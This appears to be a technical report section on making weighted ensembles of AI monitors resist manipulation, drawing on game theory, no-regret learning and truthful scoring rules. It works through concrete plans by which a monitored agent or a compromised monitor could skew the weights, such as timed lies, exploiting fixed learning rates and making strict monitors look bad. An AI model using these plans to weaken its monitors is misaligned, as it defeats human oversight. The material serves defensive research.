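The Stackelberg value is zero. The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most zero when the learner plays Right and always gets zero when the learner plays Left.

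The optimizer now plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that chooses the option with the highest total so far.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's choice up to then | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right since round 551 | 900 |

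The optimizer earns 0.9 per round in a game where no fixed strategy earns anything. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but after the first half of the game Mid is 500 behind Right in cumulative payoff, and it needs the entire second half to catch up. The optimizer gives up nothing in the first half, because Left gives it a payoff of zero whatever it plays.

Exponential weights shifts gradually, so the optimizer earns less against it in a short game. With the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound, the same plan earns about 0.57 per round over 1,000 rounds and about 0.89 per round over a million. The plan is fixed in advance and doesn't require the optimizer to see the learner's choices, so hiding the weights wouldn't defeat it.

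Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the manipulation. The learner that follows the highest total gains 50 in the first half, loses 50 in the next 50 rounds and gets zero after that. Its total is zero, the same as for always choosing Mid or always choosing Right, so its regret is also zero.

### Rules that follow cumulative averages

Deng and colleagues show that the plan works against every mean-based rule. A rule is mean-based if it gives a probability of at most γ to any option whose total payoff trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds and γ shrinks toward zero as T grows. Exponential weights is a mean-based rule. With ten monitors, a million rounds and a learning rate of 0.0043, it gives at most about 0.1% of the weight to a monitor whose total loss is 1,600 higher than the leader's.

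In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) contrast low regret, which is a guarantee about past performance, with the mean-based property, which describes what a rule will do next. This property makes a rule easy to understand, but it also lets an optimizer predict the rule. Durmann and Kleber describe how a seller can exploit a bidder that uses a mean-based rule in repeated auctions. The seller charges low prices at first, so high bids build up a good record. When prices rise, the bidder keeps bidding high because of that record.

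Finding the best plan is harder than finding a profitable one. A mean-based learner chooses mainly by the differences between its options' totals, so the optimizer has to find the most profitable path along which to move those totals. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute that path. They conjecture that the best plan either needs at most as many stages as the learner has options or keeps repeating a sequence of that length.

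Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that every efficient method sometimes falls short of the optimizer's best plan by a fixed amount per round, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result covers every mean-based rule whose γ shrinks fast enough, and it holds even if the optimizer may randomize in every round.

This hardness gives a developer little protection. It applies to specially constructed games in which the number of options grows with the game's length, while the profitable plan in the three-choice game has just two stages. An agent can also gain from manipulation without finding the best plan.

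An agent that doesn't know the payoffs has a harder task, because it has to learn about them from the learner's responses. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) discusses an earlier result that, against some mean-based rules, the agent may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions just to come close to the Stackelberg value. Against rules with low swap regret, the number grows only polynomially, but the agent has less to gain because these rules resist manipulation.

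### Swap regret

Swap regret is the most that the learner could have reduced its loss by replacing each choice, wherever it made that choice, with its own fixed alternative. For example, it might have used monitor B in every round where A was in charge, and monitor D in every round where C was. Ordinary regret allows only one alternative for all rounds.

In the three-choice game, the learner chose Left in 550 rounds and Right in 450. In the Left rounds, the optimizer played Top 500 times and Bottom 50 times, and no other single choice would have earned the learner more in total. In the Right rounds, the optimizer always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned the learner 1 each time. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

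Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with low swap regret, the optimizer earns at most V per round, plus an amount that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. To prove this, they group the rounds by the option the learner chose. In each group, the optimizer's actions average out to some mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, the learner's option was close to the best response to that strategy, so the optimizer earned little more than V in those rounds.

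The result for two options follows from this one, because with only two options, A and B, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret. Replacing every A with B is the same as always choosing B, and replacing every B with A is the same as always choosing A. If ordinary regret is low, neither replacement saves much. Exchanging A and B saves exactly as much as the two replacements combined, so it doesn't save much either.

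Any learning rule without low swap regret is manipulable in some game, according to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024). The paper also proves that all rules with low swap regret give the optimizer the same set of possible long-run outcomes. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every optimizer and much better against some. But manipulation doesn't always hurt the learner. The paper also cites work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

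### The Blum–Mansour conversion

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, show how to turn any rule with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. For K monitors, the developer runs K copies of a rule such as exponential weights. Each copy is responsible for the rounds in which one particular monitor is in charge. A round works as follows:

1. Each copy proposes its own weights for all K monitors.
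2. The developer finds weights p₁, …, p_K that stay the same after averaging the proposals, with copy i's proposal counting in proportion to pᵢ.
3. The developer draws the monitor in charge, with these weights as probabilities.
4. When the label arrives, copy i receives every monitor's loss multiplied by pᵢ and updates its own proposal.

Suppose there are three monitors, A, B and C. Copy A proposes weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for them, copy B proposes 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and copy C proposes 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The weights in step 2 are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Monitor A's weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. If monitor A makes an error with a loss of 1, copies A, B and C record losses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for monitor A.

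Step 2 ensures that the copies' losses add up to the ensemble's actual expected loss. Each copy also guarantees that replacing its monitor with any other would have reduced its loss only slightly. Adding up the K guarantees gives an upper limit on swap regret.

Hartline explains why the plan fails against this kind of rule in the three-choice game. When the learner moves from Left to Right, it starts collecting fresh evidence from the rounds in which it plays Right. In those rounds Right earns 0 and Mid would earn 1, so the learner soon moves to Mid. The optimizer then loses 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

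The protection makes the regret bound larger. For K monitors over T rounds, Blum and Mansour's bound on swap regret grows like √(TK ln K), while the bound on ordinary regret grows like √(T ln K). With ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, Hartline's form of the swap regret bound, 2√(TK ln K), is about 960, and the same form for ordinary regret gives 303. The developer would need ten times as many rounds to guarantee the same regret per round. Better algorithms can't avoid most of this increase, because Blum and Mansour also prove a lower bound of order √(TK) against an adversary that adapts.

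If the learner sees only the loss of the monitor it chose, the bounds are worse. Blum and Mansour's bound grows like K√(TK ln K), and they cite Stoltz's improvement to K√(T ln K). For ten monitors, the improved bound is still about three times as large as the full-information bound, ignoring constants.

### How monitoring differs from the game

These results assume that the learner picks one option per round, whereas an ensemble combines scores and compares the result with a threshold. With two yes-or-no monitors and a threshold of 0.3, a flag from either monitor reaches the threshold if both weights are at least 0.3. If one weight falls below 0.3, only the other monitor's flags count. Two monitors therefore give the developer three decision rules, so the protection for learners with two options no longer applies.

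Blum and Mansour's conversion also requires losses that are linear in the weights, but the number of wrong decisions made by a thresholded vote is not linear in them. The developer could meet this requirement by drawing one monitor at random each round, but would then lose the benefit of combining monitors that catch different things.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. In the strict and lenient example, suppose the developer discovers only half of the lenient monitor's misses. The lenient monitor then looks better than the strict one if the agent misbehaves in at most 2% of rounds, so the agent can double its gain with a fixed strategy. If the developer discovers only a tenth of the misses, the limit rises to 10%. Swap regret can stay low in these cases because it is computed from the recorded losses, which omit the undiscovered misses.

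The game also assumes that each round's payoffs depend only on that round's choices. Low swap regret therefore doesn't protect against delayed effects like those in the server example, which policy regret does count.

### Slow convergence and hidden information

An optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value for a long time against a rule with low swap regret. Hartline gives an example in which the optimizer chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left or Right. If the optimizer plays Up, Left gives the optimizer 1 and Right gives the learner a tiny amount, say 0.01. All other payoffs are zero. The learner's best response to Up is Right, so the Stackelberg value is zero.

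But the learner loses very little by choosing Left. For two options, a million rounds and a rule that has to allow for payoffs of up to 1, the swap regret bound is about 0.0024 per round. The learner could stay within that bound while choosing Left in every round, even if the optimizer played Up in 24% of rounds and so earned 0.24 per round. Guaranteeing that the optimizer earns no more than 0.01 per round would take about 550 million rounds.

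Rare misbehavior can create a similar imbalance between the players' payoffs. If two monitors differ on only five cases in 10,000 rounds, a weighting rule could favor the wrong one for a long time with little regret, even if those five cases mattered a great deal to the agent.

Stronger conditions are necessary when players have private information. For example, an agent may have information the weighting rule lacks about whether its current task offers an opportunity for harm. The definition of swap regret then becomes ambiguous. Suppose the learner separately sets how strictly to treat code changes and shell commands, and is strict on each half the time. It might be strict on both half the time and on neither otherwise, or it might be strict on exactly one each time. Replacing "strict on both" with "strict only on code" would change its behavior in the first case but not in the second.

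*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) addresses manipulation of learning rules with a measure called profile swap regret. The average record of both players' actions can be split into pairs of strategies in different ways, and profile swap regret is the learner's regret under the split that makes it smallest. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of games, including games with private information. An efficient algorithm can keep it to the order of √T over T rounds. Auditing the result is harder, because calculating the measure from a finished record is computationally intractable in general.

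### Several learners at once

A developer might run separate weighting rules for different products, or two companies might each run their own. Low swap regret for each rule doesn't protect the rules from being manipulated jointly. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners that both use the Blum–Mansour conversion. Each round, the optimizer and both learners choose 0 or 1. Each learner gains 1 if it matches the optimizer's choice, and the optimizer gains 1 if the learners' choices differ.

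If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, neither option gets ahead, and both learners keep choosing each with probability about one half. Because they draw independently, they disagree in about half of the rounds. If the optimizer flips a fair coin every round, one option gets ahead by chance, so both learners lean toward it and disagree less often. Under Collina and colleagues' formulas, the optimizer averages roughly 0.484 per round with the coin, compared with 0.5 for alternating. They prove that every fixed strategy earns less than alternating, although their proof guarantees a difference of only about 0.00001 per round.

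They also provide a remedy, in which the learners calculate a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The auxiliary game includes an imaginary optimizer, whose payoffs depend on how far play has strayed from the outcomes the learners want to allow. After T rounds, the average distance from those outcomes is at most √(2/T), or about 0.0014 after a million rounds. Each learner then has low swap regret, and the real optimizer can't gain from changing strategy over time. The learners need to know each other's payoffs, but not the optimizer's. In a modified version, a learner that detects another departing from the agreed algorithm switches to a standard rule with low swap regret.

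The calculation takes a lot of computation, because no one knows an efficient method for finding Nash equilibria in general games. Collina and colleagues show that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. If efficient algorithms could give several independent learners both low ordinary regret and joint protection in every game, they could also find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which researchers consider unlikely.

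Learners that share private random numbers can avoid the problem by acting as one. Rival companies might be unwilling or legally unable to do this, but a single developer could merge its rules into one learner that chooses a pair of monitors. With ten monitors in each system, the merged learner would choose among 100 pairs, and its swap regret bound over a million rounds would be about 42,900, compared with 9,600 for one system with ten monitors.

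## Monitors that are themselves dishonest or compromised

A compromised monitor's scores are unreliable because they serve an aim other than accuracy. This differs from the case where an agent steers the weights by changing its own behavior, since the monitors there still honestly score what they see. The remedy depends on the compromised monitor's aim. An influence-seeking monitor distorts its scores to gain weight and is indifferent to what the ensemble decides. A malicious monitor tries to make the ensemble err and needs weight only for that purpose.

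A monitor can be dishonest or malicious without having intentions. If a developer keeps copying or retraining whichever monitors gain the most weight, the process selects for monitors whose scores gain weight, whether or not those scores are honest. A malicious monitor could result from tampered training data, or from building the monitor on the same model as the agent if that model is misaligned.

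### A malicious monitor that knows the truth

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies an ensemble of two experts that give yes-or-no answers. The honest expert is right with probability μ in each round, independently of the past. The malicious expert knows the correct answer, the value of μ and the full history. The ensemble uses exponential weights with a fixed learning rate, so each error multiplies an expert's weight by the same factor.

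Suppose μ is 0.9, the error factor is 0.5, and two monitors start with equal weights. If the malicious monitor always lies, the ensemble has a loss of 1 in the 10% of rounds when the honest monitor is also wrong. In the other rounds, its loss equals the liar's weight, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. These smaller losses total only about 1.26, no matter how many rounds there are. The average loss therefore approaches 1 − μ = 0.10, the honest monitor's own average loss. Etesami and colleagues prove that a malicious expert who must choose all its answers in advance can cause hardly any more loss than one that always lies.

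A malicious monitor can do more damage by reacting to its current weight. *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) gives a simple strategy in which the monitor lies when its weight is 1/2. After a lie reduces its weight to 1/3, it tells the truth until the honest monitor makes an error, which brings the malicious monitor's weight back to 1/2.

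| Malicious monitor's weight | Its answer | Share of rounds | Ensemble's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Wrong | 10% | 0.550 |
| 1/3 | Right | 90% | 0.067 |
| All rounds | | 100% | 0.115 |

Each cycle adds 1/2 to the ensemble's loss when the lie succeeds and subtracts 1/3 when the malicious monitor is right and the honest one is wrong, for a net increase of 1/6. A cycle lasts about 11 rounds on average, so over 10,000 rounds the loss is about 1,150 instead of 1,000.

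Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that the average loss can't exceed 1 − μ², or 0.19 here, whatever the error factor. With a factor of 0.5 and equal starting weights, the actual maximum is 0.115. A longer cycle would pass through more weights, such as 2/3 and 1/5. But its gain per step is the average difference between neighboring weights, and no such difference exceeds 1/6.

### Why the learning rate has to fall

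An error factor of 0.5 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.693, about 30 times the rate that minimizes the regret bound for two monitors and 10,000 rounds. At the lower rate, one error hardly changes the weights, so a monitor that lies at a weight of 0.500 still has a weight of 0.494 when it next tells the truth. The same strategy would add only about 5 to the ensemble's loss over 10,000 rounds at this rate.

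A learning rate that keeps falling removes the advantage in the long run. Bayraktar and colleagues use √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t and cite a theorem that bounds the regret over N rounds by 2√((N/2) ln 2) + 0.3. The ensemble's average loss is then at most 0.112 after 10,000 rounds and 0.101 after a million, approaching 0.10.

This works only if the developer recomputes every weight from the monitors' total losses each time the rate changes. The theorem, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, covers that version. Bayraktar and colleagues' printed formula instead multiplies the existing weights by the newest factor, so early errors permanently count for more than late ones. A malicious monitor could tell the truth for 8,100 rounds, while each of the honest monitor's errors reduces its weight a lot, and then lie for 1,900 rounds, when its own errors reduce its weight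 much less. It would keep most of the weight until nearly the end. The ensemble's total loss would be roughly 1,850, and in longer records the same plan would bring the average loss per round close to 0.19. With recomputed weights, the malicious monitor would lose its advantage after about 900 lies, and the average would be 0.10.

Even the correct version limits only the average loss, so rare misbehavior can still go undetected. If five of 10,000 rounds involve misbehavior, a malicious monitor could gain almost all the weight by being right about ordinary activity and lie only about those five.

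### Why standard rules reward misreporting

An influence-seeking monitor can be modeled as one of the experts in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017). Each expert has a private belief about an event, reports whatever maximizes its expected weight, and loses weight according to the error in its report. The paper's example is pollsters, because the website FiveThirtyEight rates them by past accuracy and gives the better ones more influence on its forecasts.

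Suppose a monitor estimates a 0.49 chance that an action is misbehavior. The table compares an honest score with a score of zero.

| Reported score | Expected distance from the label | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.4998 | 0.2499 |
| 0 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 |

Under absolute loss, which is the distance between the report and the outcome, a monitor does best by reporting 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 for any belief above it. Exponential weights with this loss, as described earlier, has the same flaw. For example, if one monitor's belief that an action is misbehavior is 0.49 and a second monitor is certain, their honest scores average 0.745 with equal weights. Their reported scores are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the ensemble's score no longer reflects whether the first monitor's judgment was borderline or confident.

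Squared loss removes this incentive. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call a weighting rule incentive-compatible if an honest report always maximizes an expert's expected weight. They prove that a rule is incentive-compatible exactly when the factor that updates the weights is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest for an honest report. These weighting rules also stop groups of experts from raising their combined expected weight by lying together.

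However, the developer may care about absolute loss, for example because it acts on one randomly drawn score and counts the errors. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no weighting rule can then guarantee that regret per round shrinks to zero when regret is measured against what the experts truly believed. This is because a proper scoring rule must favor caution. An expert that always reports 0.5 has the same absolute loss as one that reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time, but only half the squared loss, so it gains weight without doing better on absolute loss. An adversary can let such an expert build a lead and then make it wrong in every round while another expert is right.

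In the worst case, a deterministic rule that uses absolute loss makes four times as many errors as the best expert's true loss. The best truthful deterministic rule in the paper has a guaranteed factor of about 3.41, compared with 2 when the experts are honest. With random choices, the factor is 2.62, compared with 1 for honest experts.

### Rules that make honest scores pay

Squared loss alone doesn't guarantee honest reports, because a monitor's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that normalizing the weights to sum to 1 brings back the incentive to misreport. Suppose one of three monitors believes the chance of misbehavior is 0.5 and knows that the other two will report 0. If the action turns out to be misbehavior, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the first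 monitor keeps gives it a larger share of the total. It therefore benefits from reporting a probability above 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, where each update multiplies a monitor's weight by 1 − 0.3 × squared loss, its best report is about 0.52. The distortion is small and shrinks as the learning rate falls.

Freeman and colleagues' rule, Weighted-Score Update, avoids the division:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (monitor's loss − ensemble's average loss))

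Here η is the learning rate, and the average uses the current weights. If two monitors each have a weight of 0.5, their squared losses are 0.04 and 0.36, and η is 0.1, the new weights are 0.508 and 0.492. They sum to 1 automatically. A monitor's new weight is a linear function of its own loss, so the report that minimizes its expected loss also maximizes its expected weight.

The regret bound for K monitors over T rounds is 2√(T ln K), or 303 for ten monitors and 10,000 rounds. This grows at the usual rate for general losses, but for squared loss a well-tuned exponential-weights rule can keep regret to the order of ln K, which doesn't grow with T. Ensuring honest scores may therefore add substantial regret under squared loss, where learning would otherwise be easy.

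If the developer sees only the report of the monitor it chose, Freeman and colleagues' regret bound grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) reduces this to about √(KT) for K monitors, the same rate as for experts that don't act strategically. With ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, the bound drops from about 1,320 to 316, ignoring constants and logarithms. One of the paper's methods keeps Freeman and colleagues' rule but subtracts a small correction from each observed loss.

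Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy only for a monitor that cares about its weight in the next round. A monitor that wants to survive until the end of the year might accept a lower weight now. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) explains why the simplest selection method, choosing whoever has the best total score, does badly here. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice, Bob and Charlie forecast 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice, who is exactly right, can't win unless she exaggerates.

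Rules that shift weight gradually suffer much less from this. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under a broad family of these rules, including exponential weights, a forward-looking expert always does worse if its report differs from its belief by more than an amount of order 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. Regret against the experts' true beliefs still grows only like √T.

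Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, remove even this small distortion with a lottery. For every past round, the algorithm draws one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises with its loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. Reporting honestly minimizes an expert's chance of getting a point in every round, so it maximizes the expert's chance of being selected in any later round. For T rounds and K experts, the regret bound grows like √(TK), apart from a logarithmic factor, so ten times as many monitors would make it about three times as large.

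The proof assumes that each expert regards the rounds as independent and that its beliefs don't depend on earlier events. Neither assumption fits monitoring well, because an agent's actions often form one long task, and a monitor's assessment of a command depends on the commands before it.

The guarantees so far mostly concern choosing one expert at a time. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, let the learner choose a set of m experts. Treating every possible set as a single expert works for choosing three monitors from ten (120 sets), but not ten from 100 (about 17 trillion). One of their more efficient methods is for cases where a single accurate member makes the whole set succeed, much as one monitor's flag can be enough to catch misbehavior. It runs m truthful rules side by side. In the worst case, it guarantees regret only against about 63%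 of the best set's total value.

### Truthful weighting for language-model feedback

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the idea to people whose feedback trains a language model. Workers compare two answers, for example about whether a road is congested, and report how likely it is that the first is better. The platform trains on the weighted average of their reports and later checks traffic sensors to see who was right. It then multiplies each worker's weight by one minus a small multiple of that worker's squared error. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximize a worker's expected total weight over time. They also prove that regret with K workers over T rounds is at most 3√((T/2) ln K), or about 322 for ten workers and 10,000 rounds.

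Their guarantee covers the raw weights, but the platform's average uses each worker's share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues' example therefore still applies, and a worker who wants influence over the average could gain slightly by exaggerating.

Coarse reward levels create a much stronger incentive to misreport. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a report within 0.2 of the truth receives a weight of 1, one within 0.5 receives 0.5, and any other report receives 0. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly but 0.6 from reporting 0.8. A developer that sorts monitors into tiers, or retires those below a fixed score, may create a similar incentive.

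The paper also proves that expectation-maximization, a common alternative, fails. This method estimates the right answers from the workers' agreement and gives more weight to those who agree with the estimate. A worker can therefore gain weight by siding with the majority, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The method is tempting for monitors because it needs no labels.

Peer prediction also avoids labels, but it scores each report by how well it helps predict other reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this to language models and proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy if the pool of participants is large enough. The proof assumes that their prior beliefs are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful for monitors built on a few related models.

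### Capping the harm from new monitors

None of these rules deters a malicious monitor, which will tell a damaging lie even if doing so lowers its weight. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) limit the damage directly with an algorithm called the Influence Limiter. They designed it for websites that recommend products from users' ratings, where one attacker can open many accounts.

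The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before a new rating counts, record the current prediction.
2. Let the rating move the prediction, but only as far as the rater's allowance permits.
3. When the true answer arrives, calculate how much the move reduced or increased the error.
4. Add that amount to the rater's allowance, or subtract it.

Every rater starts with an allowance of c/n, where n is the largest number of false identities the developer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the developer will tolerate. The most harm a rater can do on any item is c/n plus its net contribution so far. Its net harm therefore never exceeds c/n, and n identities together can do at most c. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new monitor can add at most 0.01 to the ensemble's total error, after subtracting any error it has removed. In the two-expert example, by comparison, the malicious monitor's damage reached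 150 after 10,000 rounds and kept growing.

The drawback is that the ensemble ignores part of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). The loss is only logarithmic because a larger allowance lets a good rater contribute more, so the allowance can grow multiplicatively. If an honest monitor's allowance grew by 10% with each report, it would need about 48 reports to grow from 0.01 to 1. Doubling n would add about seven reports.

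In the worst case, any algorithm that withstands n identities must discard information of order log(n/c) from every genuine rater, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser. This loss grows with n, so a system that had to withstand an unlimited number of identities would have to ignore every rater.

The cap applies to net harm, so a monitor can use good performance on easy cases to offset the harm from one important lie. The developer's loss function therefore has to reflect how bad that lie would be. If a miss has the same loss as a false alarm, a monitor could offset a disastrous miss by preventing a few false alarms. The algorithm also needs the true answer, and Resnick and Sami list correction for selection bias as future work.

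The guarantee also does not cover later, indirect damage. The algorithm measures only the immediate change in the prediction, and Resnick and Sami note that an attacker could use a rating to distort how the system interprets later ones. In the earlier server example, a monitor that helped the agent get write access would have had no harm recorded against it, because the request itself broke no rule.

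### Shared origins and correlated errors

To choose n, a developer has to know how many monitors could be compromised together. Suppose each base model has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a way that affects every monitor built on it. The chance that five monitors are all compromised is then 1% if they share a base model and one in ten billion if each uses a different one.

Copies also affect the starting weights. If nine of ten monitors are near-copies of one another and all ten start with equal weight, the independent monitor has 10% of the total. At the learning rate of 0.043 used earlier, it must make about 51 fewer errors than each copy before its weight equals their combined weight. Giving each family of monitors the same total starting weight would avoid this.

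Honest monitors with shared origins may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the study covered more than 350 models and found 60% agreement on some benchmarks. Chance would give 33% on questions with three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

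Kohli tested nine language models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best judge at 71.8%, while a majority vote of independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. The number of effective votes was also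 about two on a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

Reweighting helped little, as accuracy-weighted voting and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with the correct answers available. On a second dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the majority vote 77.7%. Exponential weights should eventually come close to the best judge's score on that dataset.

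*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In a much smaller comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies share errors even when they are confident.

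These studies tested general question answering, whereas *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine model families on code with planted flaws. Scores on the flawed code had an average correlation of about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent monitors from different families. Monitors from the same family agreed more than those from different families by 0.064, but chance could explain the difference.

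Jha's result is a reason not to choose monitors simply because they disagree. Good monitors may agree because they detect the same real flaws, while weak ones may disagree because they make different errors. For the same reason, the correlation between monitors' scores can't be used in Kohli's formula, which requires the correlation between their errors. Monitors from different model families may still protect against a compromised base model, a case Jha's test didn't cover.

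Shared errors do the most damage when the model that supplies the labels makes them too. Suppose the labeling model recognizes 80 of 100 cases of misbehavior. Monitor C catches 70 cases, all of which the labeling model recognizes. Monitor D catches 80 cases, and its misses are independent of the labeling model's, so the labeling model recognizes 64 of the cases D catches and misses the other 16.

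| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 70% | 80% |
| Recall on record | 87.5% | 80% |
| Real catches recorded as false alarms | 0 | 16 |

The weighting rule would shift weight to C, the worse monitor, and more labels from the same model would strengthen the mistake. Human reviewers could discover the mistake by checking a random sample of the cases where D and the labeling model disagree, but only if they recognize misbehavior that the labeling model misses.

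## Whether a monitored agent could decide which monitors survive

An agent that wanted weaker oversight might not have to tamper with any monitor. If the weights follow the monitors' records, it could behave in ways that make the stricter monitors look bad and take advantage once they had lost their influence. This steering argument has five premises:

1. The agent's own behavior supplies most of the data that score the monitors.
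2. The agent can work out, at least roughly, which monitors matter.
3. It acts consistently enough across sessions for the effects to add up.
4. The weighting rule responds before people step in.
5. The agent's gain outweighs its risk of exposure.

If each of the five premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. The real figure could be higher, because the premises probably aren't independent: a more capable model is more likely to satisfy several at once. Even so, a developer needs to make only one premise false for the argument to fail.

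Nobody appears to have tested the argument directly by placing a capable model under an ensemble whose weights change with the model's behavior. The nearest published work may be *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), in which a monitor learns from successful and failed runs how to combine 14 measures of a language-model agent's uncertainty. That agent makes mistakes but has no stake in how the monitor combines the measures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of detectors.

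### Detectors shifted by the activity they watched

The first premise is true of any weighting rule that learns only from deployment, and such a rule can go wrong even if every label is right. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested SpamBayes, a filter that regularly relearned from its users' mail. A simulated spammer wrote 1% of the 10,000 messages it learned from, and all of the spammer's messages were correctly labeled as spam. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would gain nothing from such a filter and might turn it off, so the spammer would benefit from the false alarms. However, the spammer's messages were conspicuously long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as much text as all the other messages combined.

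Detectors can also shift gradually. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned normal traffic patterns on a 12-site research network. A week of extra traffic, averaging 10% on the affected links, raised its miss rate from 4% to 24%. When the extra traffic grew by only 5% a week for three weeks, a later attack had about a 50% chance of going undetected.

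These results are nearly twenty years old, and much of the later work was more encouraging. *SocialFilter* (2009) gave more weight to people whose spam reports agreed with other people's, and in simulations false reporters lost most of their influence. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues rebuilt the network detector with statistics less sensitive to extreme values, and contamination then had little effect. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai studied neural detectors that keep learning while in use in industrial control systems, and reached a more reassuring conclusion about gradual contamination. *SpamDam* (2024) found that false reports at realistic rates lowered a text-message spam detector's recall by at most 1.6%.

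Some of this protection depends on the attacker producing only a small part of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that limits on the attacker's share of traffic and on the false alarm rate strictly bound what contamination can achieve. Without such limits, contamination could be effective. A monitored agent may produce nearly all the activity its monitors read, so its share of traffic isn't limited unless the developer imposes a limit.

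A video platform can use its viewers' "Not Interested" clicks to set a filter that keeps the share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit. In a newer study, *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) simulated such a filter with data from Kuaishou. About 40 coordinated users, 1% of those whose clicks set the filter, lowered the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20% while flagging at most 1% of the videos they saw. The worst case assumes that the coordinated users knew the system's internal risk scores.

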